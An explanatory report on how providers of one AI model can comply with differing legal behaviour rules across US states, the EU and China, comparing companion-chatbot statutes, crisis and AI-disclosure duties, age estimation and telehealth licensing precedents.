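# How one AI model can comply with conflicting behaviour rules in different states and countries

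## When do two jurisdictions' rules for an AI model conflict?

A small number of companies offer the same AI models to people in most of the world, through their own chat applications and other businesses' products. States and countries have different laws on what those models may say and do. A behaviour rule is a legal requirement on what an AI system may, must or must not say or do towards a user. A jurisdiction is a state, a country or a union of countries, such as the European Union, with the power to make and enforce such rules. The provider is the company that offers the AI system to users and is responsible for its behaviour. A provider with users in fifty jurisdictions has to follow fifty sets of behaviour rules, usually with one model. How difficult this is depends on how often the rules conflict, which is less often than a side-by-side reading of the statutes suggests.

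The provider can be a different company from the one that built the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI at the moment of use, distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it to others, and the user who types the questions. A bank that runs its help page on another company's model is the provider to its customers.

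### Where a provider can change a model's behaviour

A language model is a very large file of numbers. The developer sets those numbers by training, then copies the file onto many computers, where each copy can hold many conversations at once. A student in Estonia and a nurse in Ohio may get their answers from the same numbers. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) starts from this arrangement and proposes localisation, because few countries can develop a leading model themselves. Localisation means adapting an AI product to a country's language, law and customs while still using one global model.

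The provider can make such changes at four layers, the deepest of which is training. The developer trains the model to behave in certain ways, such as refusing some requests, and every copy of the model has that behaviour. A developer can also train a variant for one country. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI was discussing such a variant for the United Arab Emirates, alongside the global ChatGPT, which it planned to adjust only where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

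The next layer after training is the system prompt, written instructions that the provider places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Changing it takes no retraining, so a provider can rewrite it quickly or send different text to different users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, separates "root" rules, which apply to every copy and which no message can override, from "system" rules, which may vary with the product or with user traits such as age. An instruction that depends on the user's country would fit at the system level.

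Filters are separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a developer usually trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, and after release its inputs and outputs may also pass through filters. Some filters already use categories drawn from law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard, whose list of hazards includes defamation and intellectual property.

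The outermost layer is product settings, such as age checks, timed reminders, memory of earlier conversations, and which features are available in each country. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that users interact with a system that includes monitoring and policy enforcement as well as a model. Developers stack these layers so that one failed safeguard does less damage, a practice that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

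Most behaviour rules concern what reaches the user, so the provider can comply at whichever layer is easiest. If a law requires an hourly reminder to take a break, a timer in the application is enough. Below, "reply" means the output of the whole system after every layer has acted.

### Four relations between two rules

A jurisdiction's permitted set for a request is the set of replies its rules allow. Two jurisdictions' permitted sets for the same request can be related in four ways, shown here with invented rules.

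| Relation | The two permitted sets | Example | Can one reply satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Are the same | Both laws forbid the system to claim to be human | Yes, any reply that satisfies one |
| One stricter | One lies wholly inside the other | One law bars advice on doses of prescription drugs, the other on doses of any drug | Yes, any reply that satisfies the stricter law |
| Different in form, jointly satisfiable | Overlap, though neither contains the other | One law requires a notice that the system is an AI, the other a warning against relying on it for medical care | Yes, a reply that carries both notices |
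| Contradictory | Share nothing | One law requires the reply to name a helpline, the other forbids it | No |

As long as each jurisdiction's own rules leave at least one lawful reply, these four relations are the only ones possible. Which one holds depends on the request, so the same two laws may have identical effects for someone who wants a soup recipe and contradict each other for someone in a crisis. The four relations also apply to practices other than replies. Two jurisdictions' rules contradict each other when no single reply or practice satisfies both, as when one law requires a provider to keep a conversation for a year and another requires it to delete the same conversation after a month.

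International lawyers have disagreed for decades about how narrowly to define "conflict". Yip (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law*, sets out the two traditional definitions. Under the strict definition, two norms conflict only when complying with one means breaching the other, as when one commands an act and the other prohibits it. The broader definition adds cases in which one norm permits what the other prohibits, or exempts someone from what the other commands. A stock example is copyright protection of forty years under one norm and fifty under another. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, defends the broader definition, arguing that the strict one overlooks clashes between permissions and prescriptions. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog likewise criticises a strict definition for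 excluding the dispute over Europe's right to restrict trade in genetically modified organisms.

The strict definition is the right test of whether a provider can comply with both jurisdictions' rules, because nobody breaks a law by leaving a permission unused. But only the broader definition covers what users can lose. If a provider follows the stricter rule everywhere, people in the more lenient jurisdiction lose answers that their own law allows, because of a rule they had no vote on.

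Yip finds both definitions too mechanical, because they identify conflict from the wording of norms and ignore what the norms are for. Yip separates conflicts over ends, which need a political settlement, from conflicts over means to a shared end, which legal techniques may resolve. In AI regulation, two states disagree about means if both want to protect distressed users but require a model to give different notices. They disagree about ends if one wants its citizens to read criticism of the government and the other wants to suppress it. The distinction gives some idea of which contradictions negotiators could remove, though it does not help a provider find a lawful reply today.

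### The condition for a lawful reply

Write x for a request and P_j(x) for the permitted set of jurisdiction j. If a provider serves n jurisdictions and gives one worldwide reply r, that reply is lawful everywhere only if

r ∈ P_1(x) ∩ P_2(x) ∩ … ∩ P_n(x).

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, meaning the replies that belong to all of the sets. Adding a jurisdiction can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. Checking jurisdictions two at a time can miss a conflict. If three of them allow the replies {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, every pair has a reply in common, but all three together have none.

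A provider that varies its replies by place can comply more easily, because its reply in jurisdiction j need only be in P_j(x). It can therefore comply even where two jurisdictions contradict each other. But j must be the user's true jurisdiction, and the provider has only an estimate of it. If the provider mistakes a user in j for one in k, the reply it picks from P_k(x) is lawful only if it is also in P_j(x). Leaving the estimate to the model is risky. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that models infer the jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and that this inference can fail even when the answer is fluent and plausible. If two jurisdictions both claim authority over a conversation, as they might with a traveller, the reply must be in both sets, and varying it by place no longer helps.

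Some researchers would choose a finer test than permitted sets. In *Whose Truth?*, Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a system "geo-aligned" if, for every query and place, the distribution of its answers stays within a set tolerance of the distribution of locally appropriate answers. In their example, the question is whether one can buy pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, over the counter in the United States, where the rules vary by state. They suppose that the appropriate mix of answers is 80% "with an ID", 15% "requires prescription" and 5% a warning about doping in sport. They measure the gap from this mix by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure on which zero is a perfect match. A system that answers "with an ID" 99.8% of the time scores 0.771, while one that mixes the answers 70/20/10 scores only 0.029.

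That measure suits questions of custom and relevance, where answers can be better or worse, but a reply usually either complies with a rule or breaks it. If a jurisdiction forbids one of the three answers, a system that gives that answer once in a thousand conversations still breaks the rule, however well it scores on average. Janowicz and colleagues themselves caution that an average penalty overlooks low-probability cases.

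### Why contradictions are rarer than they look

If every jurisdiction issued only prohibitions, a model could always comply with all of them, however many there were, by refusing to answer, because a plain refusal contains none of the forbidden content.

AI developers use the same reasoning when they write rules for their own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, lists a few absolute bans and notes that Claude can always comply with all of them, because refusing breaks none of them. OpenAI's top-level rules are also mostly prohibitions, and the model should default to inaction when two of them conflict.

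This reasoning fails when a rule requires the system to speak or act, because a refusal may then break that rule. Every contradiction therefore involves at least one duty. Either one rule requires what another prohibits, or two rules require things that a single reply cannot do together, such as opening with two different sentences. Most duties to speak cause no conflict, because one reply can include several notices.

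Duties of this sort are common enough to matter. Even where no statute requires it, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude by default to refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk, and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. They also warn that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". A provider whose model refused whenever laws differed would break few prohibitions, but the model would do very little that customers would pay for.

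An invented case shows both how far rules can diverge without contradiction and how little it takes to produce one. A user writes at two in the morning, having lost a job and slept badly for a week, and asks what to do about feeling hopeless. Three invented states have rules that bear on the reply:

- Arden requires an AI system to give any user in distress the number of a crisis line.
- Borland requires it to state that it is an AI and not a clinician.
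- Corvia forbids it to diagnose a condition or recommend a treatment.

A short reply can satisfy all three rules, even though Arden's seems to require the system to step in and Corvia's seems to require it to stay out. In that reply, the system says that it is an AI and not a clinician, gives the number, and asks whether a friend could come over. A refusal alone would comply with Corvia's rule but break the other two. Suggesting a particular sleeping pill would break Corvia's.

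Suppose legislators in a fourth state, Delmar, worry about chatbots that steer vulnerable people towards unsuitable services, so they forbid AI systems to direct a distressed user to any mental health service, including crisis lines. A reply that leaves out the crisis line number can satisfy Delmar, Borland and Corvia, but it breaks Arden's rule, and a reply that includes the number breaks Delmar's. The intersection of the four permitted sets is therefore empty. A product could comply with all four only if the terms of the statutes allowed it. For example, if Arden accepted a permanent link on the edge of the screen and Delmar's ban covered only the text of the conversation, a product setting could satisfy both.

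### Three strategies, and the comparison with medicine

If the statutes leave no such gap, the provider can still give the number in Arden and withhold it in Delmar. This is geofenced behaviour, which changes with where the provider believes the user to be. A lowest-common-denominator policy is a single worldwide behaviour that every jurisdiction served allows, which in practice means following the strictest rule on each point. Harmonisation means making the rules of several jurisdictions the same, by agreement or by a higher authority. Under geofencing the reply comes from P_j(x), and under a lowest-common-denominator policy it comes from the intersection of these sets. Harmonisation changes the sets themselves. The provider can't use a lowest-common-denominator policy here unless it withdraws from Arden or Delmar. A provider can also mix the strategies, for example by giving one worldwide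 notice that the system is an AI and handling crisis lines locally.

The choice affects companies unequally. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that large companies can afford separate compliance teams for separate jurisdictions, while mid-sized ones must serve fewer places or accept legal risk. The post gives no cost figures, but the argument is plausible because much of the work of learning new rules is the same for ten thousand users as for ten million. The post argues that perfect harmonisation is impossible because governments have different priorities. It recommends closer coordination and mutual recognition, which is an agreement to accept another jurisdiction's licences, tests or rules as good enough without making them identical.

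Medicine has already tried versions of arrangements that, for AI, are still mostly proposals, and its experience offers evidence about them. When a doctor in one American state advises a patient in another by telephone or video, the rules on who may give that advice, and how, vary by state. Lawmakers and medical boards have had to decide whose rules apply, and some states have made agreements to ease practice across their borders.

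The comparison between a model and a doctor is weaker for enforcement. A doctor is one person with one licence history, so a medical board can look up past complaints and suspend the licence, and the consequences stay within one practice. A model runs as many copies, in millions of conversations and many jurisdictions at once, so an error recurs wherever the same question comes up, and one correction can reach every copy. Askell and Carlsmith therefore recommend thinking about Claude's replies as broad policies rather than individual responses. It is also less clear who should hold the licence. A doctor's training and professional duties belong to the same person, whereas one company may train a model and hundreds of others may offer it to users. If a regulator shut down a bank's chatbot, the same model would keep running in all the other products built on it.

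## Which behaviour rules differ today?

The closest real counterparts to the rules of Arden and Borland are US state laws on companion chatbots, conversational AI systems that simulate a continuing personal relationship. Twelve states had passed one by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California's governor signed a second law on 10 September. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, so more state laws will probably follow unless federal law displaces them.

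All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to help. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors. The laws differ on which products they cover, how often the AI notice must appear, how hard a provider must try to identify minors, and what should happen if a user is still in danger after a referral.

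### Which chatbots the laws reach

Most of the laws apply only to chatbots that have human-like features and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. Colorado's much broader law applies to any AI system open to the public that primarily simulates human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. That would include a general assistant such as ChatGPT, even if users don't treat it as a friend. The law exempts services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", a phrase the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) has asked the state to clarify.

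The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has a narrow definition, covering only systems that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, groups it with the laws of California, Georgia, New York, Oregon and Washington for that reason. Tobey and colleagues place Connecticut among the states with a broad definition, which does not match the text that passed.

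Oregon's definition is narrower still. *An Act Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. The definition requires all three, so a provider that switched off the unprompted questions would have a good argument that the law no longer applied to its product.

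Exemptions for business tools also vary. The bank whose help page runs on another company's model is probably exempt in Connecticut if it uses the chatbot only for customer service and does not market it as a companion. In Washington, the exemption depends on how the chatbot behaves, including whether it sustains a relationship with customers. Hawaii's law has no exemption for business chatbots. Connecticut also exempts a company that supplies a model to others but does not solely decide how it is offered to end users, so the duties stay with the chatbot's provider.

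A provider can deal with all these definitions by treating every chatbot it offers as a companion, but then people who use a chatbot to fix spreadsheets would get regular reminders that it is not a person.

### Three statutes compared

The laws of Washington, Oregon and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares their main clauses. Its Washington entries are based on the Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026). The number 988 reaches the US national suicide and crisis line.

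| Clause | Washington | Oregon | Connecticut | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice to adults | Always, at the start and every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would think the system human; no set interval | Same condition as Oregon; a permanent label, or a notice at the day's first use and every three hours | One stricter (Washington) |
| AI notice to minors | Always, at the start and every hour | Always, with a reminder at least every three hours to take a break | Same condition as for adults; a permanent label, or a notice at the day's first use and every hour | Different in form, jointly satisfiable |
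| Claims to be human | Reasonable measures to prevent them, for all users | Reasonable measures for minors only, covering claims to be sentient as well | Reasonable measures for all users | Different in form, jointly satisfiable |
| Manipulating minors | Eight listed techniques | A different list, including rewards meant to prolong use | Almost the same eight as Washington | Washington and Connecticut nearly identical; Oregon different in form |
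| When the rules for minors apply | Provider knows the user is a minor, or directs the product at minors | Provider knows or has reason to believe it | Provider knows or has reason to believe it | Different in form, jointly satisfiable |
| First sign of suicidal thinking | Refer to crisis resources, including a hotline or text line | Refer to 988 with a link, or to a youth line if the user is under 25 | Refer to treatment resources, including 988 | Different in form, jointly satisfiable |
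| Continued signs | No separate rule | "Additional intervention" based on clinical best practices | Referral consistent with clinical best practices | Jointly satisfiable if a stronger referral counts as intervention |

One design could satisfy almost every row. The chatbot would show an AI notice at the start of each conversation and every hour afterwards, adding a suggestion to take a break for users who may be minors. It would never claim to be human or sentient, would avoid every technique on any state's list, and would give the 988 link at the first sign of danger. California's first law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), fits the same design. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, reports that the law applies a reasonable-person test to the AI notice and requires break reminders every three hours when the provider knows that a user is a minor. The law also requires a warning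 that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which the provider could add to the notice.

Many clauses in these statutes require only that a provider take reasonable measures, so in this respect they are less strict than the permitted sets in the previous section. A provider is not necessarily in breach if its model claims to be human once in a million conversations, but it might be in breach if it never tested for such claims, even if the model has not yet made one.

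### Claims to be human

Tobey and colleagues single out Washington because its ban on claiming to be human protects every user, while several other states protect only minors. However, Connecticut's Act has an almost identical clause. Both laws also cover any output that conflicts with the AI notice. Anthropic's default, that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, would not be enough by itself to comply, because both laws also cover unprompted claims to be human.

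The rules are hardest to apply to fiction. Suppose an adult asks a companion chatbot to play a ship's captain, and the captain mentions a childhood in Ohio. Neither Washington's statute nor Oregon's has an exception for role play or makes clear whether that line "conflicts" with a notice at the top of the screen. Oregon's clause would not apply here because the user is an adult. A provider that followed a cautious reading of Washington's law everywhere would therefore block stories that Oregon's law does not prohibit.

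### What Connecticut's chatbots must be unable to do

Connecticut's law lets a provider offer a companion to minors if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Several accounts of the law describe a much tougher test. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), for example, wrote in May that the law forbids offering a companion to anyone under 18 if the provider could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" such behaviour. An official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a test of that kind in an earlier version, but the enacted text omits it.

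The change matters a great deal for general-purpose models, because attackers keep finding ways around their safeguards and a provider could rarely show that a model was incapable of a harmful reply. A strict capability test would have come close to banning these products for minors. The enacted test depends instead on what the provider did to prevent harm, which it can document. But the Act does not define "industry standards", so a provider has to watch what its competitors do, and its duty may grow as they improve.

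Connecticut's list of harms is also unusual because it includes offering mental health services to a minor. It makes an exception for products that are designed for that purpose and meet several conditions, including following clinical best practices and stating at the start of each interaction that the product is not a licensed professional.

### Finding out who is a minor

Washington's extra rules apply when the provider knows that a user is a minor or directs the product at minors, so a provider of a general product that never asks users their age has fewer duties. Colorado and Georgia avoid this by requiring providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age. Georgia requires this only when it is proportionate to the risk that a minor will reach features that can generate sexually explicit content. In Colorado, an age range is enough, according to a fiscal note from the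 Colorado General Assembly (2026).

California is moving in the same direction. Its second law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. It limits how long minors may use chatbots and requires providers to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill. From 1 July 2027, providers must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits (official digest, published by CalMatters, 2026). The law removes the older Californian duties that depended on knowing a user's age. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists age assurance and default settings that only a parent can change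 among the new duties.

These duties have effects outside the states that impose them. If a provider installs one age estimation system for all its users because Colorado requires it, the provider will learn that some users in Washington and Oregon are probably children. It then knows, or has reason to believe, that these users are minors, so those states' rules for minors apply. The provider can still comply with every law, but it can no longer avoid the rules for minors in the more lenient states by not knowing its users' ages.

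### Crisis protocols and the clinical standard

State crisis protocols differ mainly in what they require when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require providers to plan for escalation. Oregon also requires the provider to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does next. Connecticut applies a clinical standard at the same point, though to a referral rather than an intervention, so Oregon's requirement is not as close to unique as Tobey and colleagues suggest.

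The terms "evidence-based methods" and "clinical best practices" have no settled meaning for a chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *SB 5 in Five* that Connecticut's Act defines neither, so providers may not know which detection tools or clinical advice will suffice. Oregon's law has the same weakness, and more people have a reason to test it in court because anyone who suffers a loss or injury from a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In Connecticut, only the attorney general can enforce the companion rules. Every copy of a model tends to repeat the same mistake, so damages under Oregon's law could grow quickly.

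Crisis rules also limit how uniform a worldwide product can be, because a useful referral requires at least a guess at the user's country. The 988 line, for example, serves people in the United States. A provider that gave the number to a distressed user in Estonia would break none of these statutes but would not help that user.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state held a hearing on the details as late as 26 October 2026. The law does not require the attorney general to write rules for chatbots, but according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office chose to do so to make the duties clearer, including what providers must put in their annual reports. On 11 August, the office proposed the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology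 & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which cover both chatbots and automated decisions about individuals. It issued a revised interim draft on 6 October.

The interim draft kept the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that companies need at least twelve months after the final text. The department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this policy would not bind it later. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but a provider would have little time to build an age estimation system between a late October hearing and the new year. EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy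 group Fairplay jointly asked for stronger rules.

Age estimation may be the most important part of Colorado's rulemaking for a provider that serves many states. The Future of Privacy Forum asked Colorado to make its age estimation rules flexible and interoperable. A provider can build one system if Colorado accepts methods that other states also accept, but if Colorado prescribes its own method, the provider needs either a separate Colorado version or a worldwide system that meets Colorado's specification.

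### Therapy and professional titles

Several of the companion laws forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals. Colorado extends the ban to other licensed occupations, including dietitians and attorneys. A separate Oregon law, in force since January 2026, aims to stop AI systems from posing as nurses, according to JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI*. A model can satisfy all these bans by never claiming to hold any licence.

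At least eight states also have laws aimed specifically at AI and mental health care. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the earliest, in 2025, and Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont have followed. The three early laws take different approaches:

- Illinois was the first state to ban AI for mental health treatment, as TechTarget's *How providers can navigate the patchwork of state health AI laws* reports. Licensed therapists there may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it conduct therapy with a client.
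- Nevada forbids a provider to represent that its AI can deliver professional mental health care, or to offer a system specifically programmed to deliver it.
- Utah allows mental health chatbots on conditions. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, and the provider faces limits on advertising and on sharing what users type.

A provider could offer a chatbot that guides users through a course of treatment for depression in Utah, but not in Illinois. Illinois's rule is stricter, but the two do not conflict, since Utah does not require anyone to offer such a product. The practical difficulty is deciding where treatment begins. In all three states, a chatbot can give a crisis number to a user who writes about feeling hopeless and suggest calling a friend. General information about sleep is probably allowed too. A week of daily exercises tailored to the user's symptoms looks much more like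 therapy, even if the provider never calls it that.

### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's rule on disclosure resembles Oregon's more than Washington's. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must be told no later than the first interaction, but the article does not require reminders every hour or every three hours. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. A clear notice of the kind Washington requires would ordinarily satisfy it.

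China regulates what an AI system says about the world as well as what it says about itself. *EADC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of how well models recognise legal risks, contrasts the EU's emphasis on fundamental rights, transparency and market access with China's focus on content safety and data governance. China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image or undermines national unity. When a provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

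In December 2025, China also proposed rules for human-like chat services. The draft, which may still change, would require a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. These requirements have much in common with the American laws, and a provider could meet both sets of notice rules by following the strictest version of each. Having a human take over would cost far more than giving the user a hotline number.

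Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy is a severe speech restriction that isn't specific to AI. Section 112 of the Criminal Code sets a prison sentence of three to fifteen years for defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir apparent or regent. It is uncertain how a court would apply the law to a chatbot's reply, or whom it would hold responsible. A cautious provider would still have the model decline to give users in Thailand critical opinions of the king.

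These speech restrictions are stricter than American and European law but do not directly contradict it. No American or European behaviour rule discussed here requires a chatbot to criticise the Chinese government or the Thai king, so a refusal is lawful in all of these places. Yet the restrictions create the widest differences in what users can learn, and they are conflicts over ends in Yip's sense, which no common form of notice can resolve.

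### Which contradictions survive scrutiny

Business groups often describe state AI laws as conflicting. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that several groups told Colorado's attorney general that the draft rules might conflict with existing laws. Many such complaints are about the burden of compliance. Crenshaw, for example, objects that the draft rules on automated decisions would make companies name each source of personal data, while the Colorado Privacy Act uses categories of sources. A company could satisfy both by naming each source and its category, at greater cost.

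A provider can meet both a duty to estimate age and a duty to collect little data, provided that regulators accept the less intrusive methods. European data protection law limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and a provider based in Europe has to follow it for users in Colorado too. Colorado accepts an age range, so the provider can record "under 18" without keeping a birth date or a photograph. California's Digital Age Assurance Act describes one method, in which an application asks the phone's operating system or app store for the user's age bracket. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 1119 would have let providers skip age verification if they gave every user the protections meant for children.

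Crisis duties and therapy bans come closer to contradicting each other. Connecticut defines "mental health service" to include crisis intervention, and restricts companion chatbots from offering such services to minors. Oregon requires "additional intervention" when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts. If a 15-year-old keeps writing about self-harm after seeing the 988 crisis line number, a model that gives the same reply worldwide seems unable to comply with both laws.

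On the most likely reading, Connecticut's law doesn't conflict with Oregon's. Connecticut's definition covers treatment and services that would require a licence if a human provided them, and the same Act requires referrals to 988, so it cannot forbid referrals. The chatbot could repeat the number more firmly, offer to place the call and urge the user to find a trusted adult. That would comply with Connecticut's law, and with Oregon's if clinicians accept it as an adequate intervention. If clinicians concluded that the chatbot should work through a safety plan with the user, as a counsellor might, the two laws could conflict. Illinois's ban on AI therapy would raise the same question for adults.

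California's duty to alert parents creates a conflict that affects fewer products but is harder to avoid. Utah forbids providers of mental health chatbots from sharing users' messages with third parties, with limited exceptions. If a product counts as a companion in California and as a mental health chatbot in Utah, its provider may break Utah's law by alerting the parents of every minor who mentions self-harm, but would break California's by alerting none. An alert that reveals nothing the child typed might reduce the problem, though it would still disclose information about the child's health. A court might also decide that a parent who manages the child's account is not a third party. Without such a reading, the provider has to treat users in the two states differently. That would still leave difficult cases, such as a Utah teenager on holiday in California.

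The clearest remaining contradiction is between Chinese and EU law. China's Interim Measures require a provider to report users who use its service for illegal activities, which can include political speech. EU data protection law applies to a company established in the EU wherever its users are, and a foreign authority's demand is not by itself a lawful ground for handing over their data. If a European company offered a chatbot to the public in mainland China, Chinese law could therefore require it to report a dissident while EU law prohibited it from doing so. Changing the chatbot's behaviour by location would not help, because both laws would cover the same user. The company would have to stay out of China or serve it through a separate business outside the reach of EU law. The problem is mostly hypothetical for the leading American chatbots, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs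 in mainland China.

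## How does telehealth decide whose rules apply?

When a doctor in one American state advises a patient in another by video or telephone, the law generally treats the doctor as practising medicine where the patient is. The doctor therefore needs a licence from the patient's state and has to follow that state's rules. In Medical Xpress' *Doctors across state borders* (2022), Juan Andino, a urologist in training at the University of Michigan, says that before the pandemic, having only a Michigan licence ruled out a telehealth visit with a patient who lived 45 minutes away in Ohio.

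The patient's location determines which entry rules and conduct rules apply. Entry rules, such as a requirement to hold a state medical licence, govern who may offer a service. Conduct rules cover how to carry it out, including which drugs a doctor may prescribe by video. In *Bryman v. Murphy*, the federal judge Bibas (2025) cites a New Jersey decision that applied local law to malpractice claims too. The New Jersey court reasoned that patients and professionals expect the law of the state that issued the licence to govern treatment in that state.

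Which rules apply depends on where the patient is during the visit, not where they live. A doctor licensed only in Pennsylvania could hold a video visit with a New Jersey resident who had driven to Philadelphia, but would break New Jersey law if the patient took the same call at home.

### The pandemic waivers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, all 50 states let out-of-state clinicians hold telehealth visits with state residents. According to the plaintiffs in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (Hardiman, 2026), New Jersey let out-of-state doctors continue any kind of telemedicine with existing patients and treat anyone remotely for COVID-19. The plaintiffs said qualified doctors could also get a free temporary licence within 24 hours of applying.

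A University of Michigan team studied telehealth use from 2017 to 2020 among older people covered by traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Telehealth visits across state lines rose sharply, but their share of all Medicare telehealth visits stayed roughly the same. The waivers may still have mattered, because much of that growth might have been unlawful without them. These figures can't separate the effect of the waivers from that of the general move to remote care.

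In the vast majority of the cross-border visits, the patient and clinician had an established relationship, and 64% of the visits were between neighbouring states. Interstate visits made up less than 1% of telehealth visits in some states in 2020, but between 4% and 9% in places such as Vermont, New Hampshire and Washington, D.C. Rural patients were more likely than others to cross a state line for care, in person or remotely (18% compared with 13%).

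By June 2022 the waivers had expired in most states and were about to expire in the rest. The Michigan data end in 2020, so they do not show how many patients lost a remote doctor afterwards. They also leave out patients who were travelling or staying at a second home, for whom a location-based rule is most awkward. The waivers are limited evidence about AI because most of these clinicians already knew their patients, whereas a chatbot often starts without a medical record or an earlier examination.

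### Two specialists against New Jersey

After New Jersey's waivers ended, two specialists asked the federal courts to let them advise patients there without a New Jersey licence. Shannon MacDonald treats rare childhood cancers at Massachusetts General Hospital. One of MacDonald's patients, J.A., had proton therapy at 18 months and is now a teenager in New Jersey who has a yearly scan in case the cancer returns. When an earlier scan showed an anomaly, J.A. was living in New York, and MacDonald was able to advise by telemedicine. Paul Gardner, a neurosurgeon in Pittsburgh, wanted to discuss treatment by video with patients in New Jersey. Another plaintiff, Hank Jennings, had surgery in Pittsburgh and wanted follow-up consultations without travelling back.

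The plaintiffs alleged that a New Jersey licence costs an out-of-state doctor $550 and takes three months on average. Through the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, an agreement that speeds up applications between member states, a licence costs $700 and takes "weeks". Massachusetts and Pennsylvania both belong to the compact, according to *Out-of-state doctors need NJ license to treat residents here via telehealth* (Stainton, 2026). The doctors objected to proving again what their home states had already checked, not to New Jersey's standards.

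The trial court dismissed the case, and on 31 August 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal. The case ended before either side had to produce evidence, so the judges assumed the plaintiffs' factual claims were true.

Most of the opinion concerns free speech. Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass that test. Hardiman, writing for the court, held that New Jersey's law is based on content because whether a doctor breaks it depends on what the doctor says. A doctor in Boston needs no licence to talk to someone in New Jersey about football, but needs one to tell them that a scan shows a tumour. New Jersey argued that it was regulating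 the practice of medicine, which is mostly conduct. The court rejected this argument because these doctors wanted only to talk.

Even so, Hardiman declined to apply strict scrutiny, because of the long history of medical licensing. In 1518, Henry VIII gave London's College of Physicians the power to license doctors, when English physicians did little besides observe, talk and prescribe. New York and New Jersey passed licensing laws before the American Revolution. Hardiman acknowledges that states rarely enforced the early laws and repealed most of them before the Civil War. But every state had a licensing law again by 1898, and those laws have continued to cover advice. Hardiman also saw little risk of censorship, since licensing laws don't favour either side in medical disputes and people without a licence may still discuss medicine in public.

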